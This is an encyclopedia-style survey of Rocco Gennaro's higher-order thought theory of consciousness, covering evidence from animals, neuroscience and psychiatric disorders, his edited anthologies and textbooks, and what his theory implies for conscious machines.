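Even if the jays remember their own past, that does not show that they have HOTs. In *Animals, consciousness, and I-thoughts*, Gennaro (2012) defines "I-thoughts" as thoughts about one's own mental states or about oneself in some sense. The thought "I hid worms here" is about oneself, but it is about an action, and a HOT must be about a mental state. Gennaro needs the jay to think something more like "I am remembering hiding worms", and nothing in the experiment requires such a thought.

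Experiments on uncertainty are more promising, because they concern the animal's own state of mind. Gennaro describes a dolphin that learned to press one paddle when a sound matched a sample and another when it differed in pitch. The experimenters then made the differences very small and added a third paddle, "Escape", which earned more than a wrong answer but less than a right one. The dolphin used it much as humans and rhesus monkeys did in similar tests. Gennaro concludes that the dolphin knew it did not know the answer.

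Carruthers denies that such results force us to attribute thoughts about mental states to animals. The dolphin might press Escape just because neither of the other paddles attracts it strongly. Gennaro replies that it is simpler to explain similar behaviour in humans and dolphins by similar mental processes than to construct an elaborate alternative for the dolphin. This is a good reason to treat the two species alike, but it does not show which process they share. Humans might also press Escape without thinking that they are uncertain, and Carruthers could then explain both cases as he explained the tomato.

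Researchers also disagree about whether we can use a theory developed from human cases to determine which animals are conscious. Jonathan Birch argues that this approach is generally problematic because we cannot simply carry such theories over to other species. Berger and Mylopoulos (2024), in *HOTT and heavy*, defend using HOT theory this way. The problem is less pressing for Gennaro, who has other reasons to think that animals are conscious and needs only to show that HOT theory is compatible with that view. His evidence makes this compatibility possible for dolphins and monkeys, but supports it much less for "most animals", the group his sixth thesis covers.

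### Do higher-order thoughts need the prefrontal cortex?

The seventh thesis is about the brain. Many researchers expect to find HOTs in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer. If they are right, that would be a problem for the fifth and sixth theses, because the region matures slowly in children and many animals have little or nothing like it. Gennaro told Bright that he does not think all HOTs require prefrontal activity. He expects to find them in whichever areas represent the self, because he regards a HOT as a form of self-consciousness.

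Hakwan Lau, Rosenthal and Brown favour the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the region. Part of their evidence comes from a 2006 study by Lau and Richard Passingham. Volunteers saw a diamond or a square, followed by another shape that made it harder to see. They pressed a button to identify the first shape, then reported whether they had seen it or guessed. By changing the timing, the experimenters created two conditions in which volunteers were right equally often but reported seeing the shape more often in one than in the other. Brain scans showed more activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in that condition, a difference that better performance could not explain.

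Gennaro objects in the 2012 book that such experiments "tend to demand explicit verbal reporting and introspection", so the prefrontal activity might reflect introspection rather than the unconscious HOTs in ordinary seeing. Brown quotes this passage and replies that the volunteers pressed buttons and judged things outside themselves, which does not require introspection.

Brown is right about the first answer, but the second, in which volunteers say whether they saw a shape or guessed, seems to be a report on their own minds. A better reply to Gennaro is that the volunteers had to give this second answer in both conditions, so the need to give it cannot by itself explain why activity was higher in one. Gennaro could still say that people introspect more when they have seen something clearly, but he would need evidence for that.

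Studies of brain damage also suggest that the prefrontal cortex matters for conscious sight. People with blindsight have damage to the main visual area of the brain but can correctly guess features of objects they say they cannot see. *A little history goes a long way* describes a patient who had blindsight in only part of the visual field, and whose prefrontal cortex was more active during conscious sight than during blindsight. It also describes monkeys in which surgeons damaged the frontal and parietal areas on one side of the brain and cut off visual signals to these areas on the other. The monkeys then behaved as though blind, although they still had some visual cortex. Because the damage included parietal areas, which are further back in the brain, the result does not show that the prefrontal cortex alone was responsible.

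*The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex* comes closer to meeting Gennaro's objection. The study recorded from electrodes inside participants' brains and minimised the effect of preparing a movement to report what they had seen. It still found activity linked to visual awareness between 200 and 300 milliseconds after the image appeared, mostly in the middle part of the lateral prefrontal cortex, so the activity is unlikely to have been only preparation for a report. But participants had to judge whether they had seen the image, so Gennaro could still attribute the activity to introspection.

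A larger study from 2025 gives his view some support. The Cogitate Consortium, which set out to test two rival theories of consciousness, showed clearly visible images to 256 people and measured their brain activity by three methods. It found information about the images in part of the frontal cortex as well as in visual areas, but only limited information in the prefrontal cortex about some of the features that people consciously saw. The consortium was not testing HOT theory, but if HOTs determine what an experience is like, whichever region realises them should contain information about everything a person consciously sees. The limited information in the prefrontal cortex is therefore a difficulty for anyone who places HOTs only there, unless the methods were too coarse to detect more.

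Gennaro's own proposal also has a weakness. Looking for areas that represent the self may lead back to the front of the brain, because neuroscientists often connect thinking about oneself with the medial prefrontal cortex. He can reply that experimenters usually find this activity by asking people to reflect on themselves, which is again introspection, though he then has no clear way to identify the unconscious HOTs in ordinary perception. In *Consciousness, Higher-Order Thoughts, and the Brain*, Gennaro (2013) called a neural account desirable, but most of it has yet to be developed.

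### Disowned limbs and inserted thoughts

Some psychiatric and neurological disorders threaten HOT theory more directly, because patients seem to have conscious states they do not regard as their own. In somatoparaphrenia, which usually follows damage to the right side of the brain, patients deny that a limb is theirs. One patient, FB, said that her left hand was her niece's. While blindfolded, she felt nothing when the examiner announced a touch to her own hand, but she reported feeling the touch when the examiner announced it as one to her niece's hand. Caleb Liang and Timothy Lane argued in 2009 that such a patient represents the sensation as someone else's. If so, she has a conscious sensation without the thought "I am feeling a touch".

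Rosenthal replied that she is aware of the sensation as her own and is wrong only about its location. Lane and Liang asked why she could not also be wrong about whose sensation it is, since Rosenthal allows higher-order thoughts to misdescribe their targets in other ways.

Gennaro gave a further defence in *Disturbed consciousness* (2015), a collection he edited, and later restated it. In *Inserted Thoughts and the Higher-Order Thought Theory of Consciousness* (2021), he points out that many of these patients feel nothing in the limb, so there is no conscious sensation to explain. When a patient does feel something, Gennaro thinks she has both a conscious feeling of touch and a conscious, delusional belief that the limb, and so the sensation, belongs to someone else. On his account, each state has its own HOT, and the conflict between them is part of the delusion. Alexandre Billon and Uriah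 Kriegel support this reading. They know of no patient who claims to feel sensations that are not her own, as opposed to feeling touch in someone else's limb.

Gennaro also answers Lane and Liang's question about mistaken ownership, arguing that the "I" in a HOT cannot fail to match its target because the target's content is about the outside world and does not represent the subject as an object. But a HOT could still attribute a sensation to the wrong person, just as a name tag can give the wrong owner of a coat that has no other name on it. If that happened, HOT theorists would have to say that the sensation was not conscious or give up the requirement that the thought be about oneself. FB's case cannot settle the matter, because the required HOT is normally unconscious and she could not be expected to report it.

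Thought insertion is a symptom of schizophrenia in which a patient believes that someone else has put thoughts into her mind. One patient said that thoughts such as "kill God" came from "this chap, Chris", and then said they were Chris's thoughts. Gennaro again finds two conscious states, the thought itself and the belief that someone else inserted it. He draws on G. Lynn Stephens and George Graham, who distinguish the sense that a thought occurs in one's mind from the sense of producing it. A song can run through someone's head without any effort from her. If a patient experiences a complicated thought in the same passive way, she may conclude that another person is its source.

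This works well when patients say only that a thought came from elsewhere, but it is harder to apply when they make the stronger claim that the thought is another person's. Gennaro notes that even this claim begins with something like "I am having", so it still refers to the patient. But the grammar of a spoken report is poor evidence about the content of an unconscious thought. Gennaro also suggests that two people might sometimes share a mental state. His example is Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins joined at the head, each of whom seems to know what the other is seeing or feeling. Patients with schizophrenia have no such connection to another person's brain, so the twins' case shows at most that a patient's claim makes sense, not that it could be true of her.

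Patients with Cotard syndrome may believe that they are dead or do not exist. One said, "I speak, breathe and eat, but I am dead". This might seem to be a problem for HOT theory, because someone who denies her own existence might be unable to think "I am in mental state M". Gennaro replies that she has a conscious feeling of being unfamiliar to herself and a delusional belief that she does not exist, each with its own HOT. She may have formed the belief to explain the feeling, or the belief may just express it, and he thinks HOT theory is compatible with either.

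His argument is stronger about Cotard syndrome than about inserted thoughts, because a person can think about something while denying that it exists, as an atheist does with God. A patient who denies her own existence is still thinking about herself. The philosopher Marie Guillot suggests that Cotard patients are aware of their experiences but not of themselves as having them. Gennaro finds this somewhat plausible. He adds that even healthy people are not conscious of themselves in this way until they introspect, so in his view the patients' unusual sense of themselves belongs to introspection and not to ordinary experience.

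## Anthologies, textbooks and the question of conscious machines

Gennaro's 2015 chapter on patients who disown their limbs appeared in one of several anthologies he edited. He has also written and edited encyclopedia articles and produced introductory books for students. Nearly everything he has published about machines is in these kinds of work.

### The edited volumes

The first collection Gennaro co-edited was on the rationalists. Its publisher recommended it to novices as well as advanced scholars, but a reviewer in the *Philosophical Review*, excerpted on the online directory PhilPeople, thought it would take "a remarkably sophisticated novice" to get much from it. Gennaro wrote an introduction for each of the four collections on consciousness that followed.

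Gennaro edited *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2004), the first anthology devoted to the subject. The page *Rocco J. Gennaro* from its publisher, John Benjamins, lists fourteen new essays, some defending higher-order theories and others criticising them. Alex Byrne, whose 1997 paper contains many of the standard objections, wrote one. In another, Carruthers classed his own theory with those that treat the higher-order state as a kind of perception. In his second chapter, Gennaro answered Carruthers on animals and Levine on misrepresentation.

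*The Interplay between Consciousness and Concepts* (2007) appeared as both a book and a double issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. One dispute in this area is about the richness of experience. Someone who glances around a crowded market seems to see far more than she could apply concepts to in that moment, which poses a difficulty for conceptualists. Gennaro gave talks on this argument in 2009 and 2010, then defended conceptualism in his 2012 book.

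For *Disturbed Consciousness* (2015), Gennaro asked philosophers and other scholars to examine mental disorders in light of particular theories of consciousness. The contributors consider how a theory could explain a disorder and whether the disorder counts against the theory. The second question is more useful, because an ingenious theorist can usually describe a disorder in a way that fits the theory. Gennaro's curriculum vitae lists a $4,834 grant from his university in 2012 for work on this topic. He also edited a lighter collection, *The Who and Philosophy* (2016), with Casey Harison. It includes his chapter on whether people with dissociative identity disorder (once called multiple personality disorder) are responsible for what they do.

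*The Routledge Handbook of Consciousness* (2018) has the widest range of the four. Gennaro was already editing it when Bright interviewed him in 2015, and he expected it to appear in 2017. The chapter on representational theories, the family that includes HOT theory, comes fairly early in the book, and the chapters on disorders and animals come much later. Gennaro wrote the first two of these and left the one on animals to Sean Allen-Hermanson, although Gennaro had been publishing on the subject since 1993.

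### Work for encyclopedias

Since spring 2006, Gennaro has been the area editor for philosophy of mind and cognitive science at the free Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. By 2022 he had reviewed more than thirty articles for it. He also wrote two of its entries, one on higher-order theories and a broader one from 2005, "Consciousness", which he revised in 2012.

In the broader entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gennaro treats his opponents fairly. He explains Rosenthal and Weisberg's answer to the problem of misrepresentation before his own, and says that the debate continues. He also makes two concessions that he rarely makes elsewhere. The first is that higher-order theorists "have been slow to address" the hard problem. The second concerns the idea that one part of a mental state represents another, which his own wide intrinsicality view relies on. He says this idea needs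 more development and is "perhaps somewhat mysterious".

He is less enthusiastic about quantum theories, which locate consciousness in events at a much smaller scale than brain cells. He worries that their defenders explain one puzzling thing by another. Still, in 2014 he published a chapter with Paavo Pylkkänen and Stuart Hameroff, a leading defender of such theories, on what they called "deeper-order thought".

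In 2020 Gennaro joined Carruthers as second author of the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on higher-order theories. Both hold that consciousness depends on higher-order thought, but they had argued about animal consciousness for almost thirty years. In his own "Consciousness" entry, Gennaro writes that most philosophers accept that a significant portion of the animal kingdom can have conscious states, and cites Carruthers as a notable exception.

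### Dialogues and a textbook

Gennaro's *Mind and Brain* (1996) uses a conversation to introduce the mind-body problem, the question of how mental life is related to the brain. He revised the book substantially for a second edition in 2020. According to the description on PhilPeople, it has introduced many thousands of students to the subject.

Its topics include immortality, materialism and two arguments for dualism, the view that the mind is not physical. Descartes's "divisibility argument" is that a body can be cut into parts and a mind cannot, so the mind must be distinct from the body. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy have cut the nerve fibres between the two halves of some patients' brains, and philosophers have wondered whether these "split-brain" patients have two centres of consciousness. That possibility makes it less certain that a mind cannot be divided. The "argument from introspection"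 is usually that we know our mental states by looking inward, but do not know our brain states that way, so the two must differ. The standard reply is that we can know one thing in two ways, just as people recognised the evening star long before they knew that it was Venus.

A dialogue lets a teacher make a good case for each side without saying who is right. Gennaro gives his own opinion on immortality elsewhere, for instance in "The Argument from Brain Damage Vindicated", a 2015 chapter he wrote with Yonatan Fishman for a book against belief in life after death. He had also used the dialogue form for ethics, in *A Dialogue on Ethical Issues of Life and Death* (2002).

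*Consciousness* (2017) is a more conventional textbook. Routledge describes it as a "fair-minded critical survey" and lists five chapters:

1. the metaphysics of consciousness, including kinds of dualism and materialism
2. neuroscience and attention
3. representational and cognitive theories
4. psychopathology
5. animals and machines

The book has chapter summaries, annotated reading lists and a glossary, which make it suitable for a course. Routledge prints praise from four philosophers, including Jacob Berger, who has defended HOT theory. Because the publisher chose these endorsements, they carry less weight than independent reviews.

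The University of Southern Indiana's announcement, *On the bookshelf* (2017), mentions some of the cases in the book, such as phantom limb pain and synaesthesia, in which a person may see a colour when reading a letter or number. It also mentions that Gennaro asks whether artificial intelligence will advance until machines are conscious. Neither the announcement nor Routledge's description gives his answer.

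### Turing, Searle and Commander Data

Gennaro had long taught this subject. Indiana State added his course "Minds, Machines, and Cognition" in December 1997, and he taught it four times. At Southern Indiana he introduced a course in cognitive science and taught an honours seminar on science fiction and philosophy. Outside the dialogues and textbook, he discusses machines most fully in the "Consciousness" entry, concentrating on Alan Turing and John Searle.

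Turing proposed in 1950 that we should say a machine thinks if it can convince an interrogator who can't see it that it is human. Gennaro replied that Turing was probably too optimistic about what machines could do. He wrote that most programs were specialised and that nobody could ask one about virtually anything, as Turing had imagined. Chatbots such as ChatGPT have since made this remark out of date.

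His other reservation applies however capable the programs are. A machine might use the word "red" correctly without having any sensation of red, or even grasping what the word means. Many philosophers therefore refuse to treat conversation alone as proof of experience. But conversation is also much of our evidence that other people have experiences. We also know that other people have brains like ours, but that only helps to settle the matter for machines if experience requires a brain.

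Searle's Chinese Room argument, from 1980, holds that running a program is not enough for understanding. Searle imagines sitting in a room with English instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and by following the instructions he passes back sensible answers in Chinese, though he understands none of the language. He argues that a computer running a program does no more than this. His larger claim is that meaning cannot come from rules for manipulating symbols. Some critics answer that the whole system, including the instructions, understands Chinese even though the man inside it does not.

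Gennaro doesn't say who wins this exchange. He thinks the argument is of lasting interest because of two further issues, the first being the difference between simulating a thing and duplicating it. A computer model of a hurricane is not a hurricane, and Searle says the same about computer models of thought. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a computer that simulates a pocket calculator really does add. Searle needs a reason to think that understanding is more like a hurricane than like addition.

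The other issue is what a conscious thing has to be made of. Searle holds that computers lack the right "causal powers", which biological brains have. Gennaro says that even a materialist can accept something like this, because not every kind of matter can produce consciousness, just as not every kind conducts electricity. But he also asks why biology should be necessary, why a suitably built robot couldn't be conscious, and how we could ever tell.

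He leaves those questions open and concludes that, whatever the answers, a truly conscious Commander Data (the android in *Star Trek*) is "at best, still just science fiction". This is his clearest statement about machines in his own voice. It concerns what engineers could build at the time and doesn't rule out a conscious machine in principle. He wrote it years before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, so it isn't a judgement on them.

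### The 2026 dialogues

Gennaro returned to the dialogue form for his most recent book, which came out on 21 January 2026. Gennaro (2026), in *Dialogues on Minds, Machines, and AI*, invents three college seniors who are about to go to graduate school. Sue is finishing a double major in philosophy and cognitive science, John specialises in computer engineering, and Amy is a psychology major. They meet for lunch on five days, and each day has its own subject:

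- **Day 1:** the early history of AI and of cognitive science
- **Day 2:** Searle's argument about the man in the room
- **Day 3:** neural networks, made of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells, and the deep learning built on them
- **Day 4:** the metaphysical questions that AI raises
- **Day 5:** the ethical ones

The students also discuss science fiction films, ChatGPT, deepfakes, robot creativity, the theory that thinking is a kind of computation, and the "modularity" hypothesis that the mind contains specialised parts which work largely on their own. The book is for undergraduates and general readers, requires no background in philosophy or computing, and ends with a glossary and study questions.

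The publisher says that the conversations do not advocate any particular viewpoint. Sue therefore does not necessarily speak for Gennaro just because she studies his subjects, and he does not necessarily endorse an argument just because one of the students seems to win with it.

### What his theory implies for machines

Gennaro does not seem to have said in his own voice whether any present AI system is conscious, though his theory suggests what he would need to ask to decide. His 2022 curriculum vitae lists 64 numbered articles, chapters, reviews and encyclopedia entries, none with machines or artificial intelligence in its title.

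Gennaro has distinguished having a mind from being conscious since his dissertation. If he is right, a machine might think even if there is nothing it is like to be that machine. To be conscious, it would also need higher-order thoughts (HOTs), which are thoughts about its own mental states. Searle's argument would be a serious obstacle, because if running a program never produces meaning, it never produces a thought about anything, and so it can't produce a HOT.

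If Searle is wrong, higher-order theories may make consciousness too easy to build. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, explains why in *AI and Consciousness* (2026). He cites Gennaro's 2012 book in only two notes, but his arguments about higher-order theories in general also apply to Gennaro's. Any computer that can read its own memory represents its own processing, at least in some sense. If that is enough for consciousness, most computers are already conscious. A higher-order theorist can reply that this is the wrong kind of self-representation, that the computer's internal states are the wrong kind of thing to represent, or that consciousness requires something more.

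Gennaro's answer to the problem of the rock commits him to the second reply, but it leaves open which machines would qualify. If a state is mental because of its causal role in the organism, a machine's state might count if it had the same role, provided that a machine can take the place of an organism. If a mental state has to be a certain kind of brain process, a machine would need something like a brain to have one. In the encyclopedia entry, he describes conscious states as global states of the brain, which sounds closer to the stricter condition, though he was explaining human consciousness there and not setting a test for machines.

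The machine would also need a concept of itself. The simplest kind Gennaro recognises only distinguishes one's own body from other things, and a robot that keeps track of its own arms might have something like it. It is harder to say what would count as the body of a chatbot that runs on many servers at once. The machine would need concepts of mental states too, which are already the harder requirement for squirrels and newborn babies to meet.

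Other higher-order theorists have been more definite. As Schwitzgebel reports, Hakwan Lau thinks a conscious robot would be fairly straightforward to build. It might need cameras, a way to compare the images they produce, and a way to estimate how likely those images are to be wrong. Axel Cleeremans's theory requires much more, including that the system learn to represent itself as one agent among others, but it does not rule out a machine that does so.

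Schwitzgebel doubts that any of these theories can settle the matter soon. The experiments that support them involve humans and other vertebrates, and what holds for vertebrates may not hold for machines. Gennaro could try to avoid this problem by relying on the Transitivity Principle. If being in a conscious state while totally unaware of it is a contradiction, as he suspects, then the principle holds for machines as well as people. Schwitzgebel objects to a similar argument by Rosenthal on the grounds that "conscious of" can mean either knowing about something or having an experience. The two normally go together in adult humans, but it isn't a contradiction to suppose that one could occur without the other in something built very differently.
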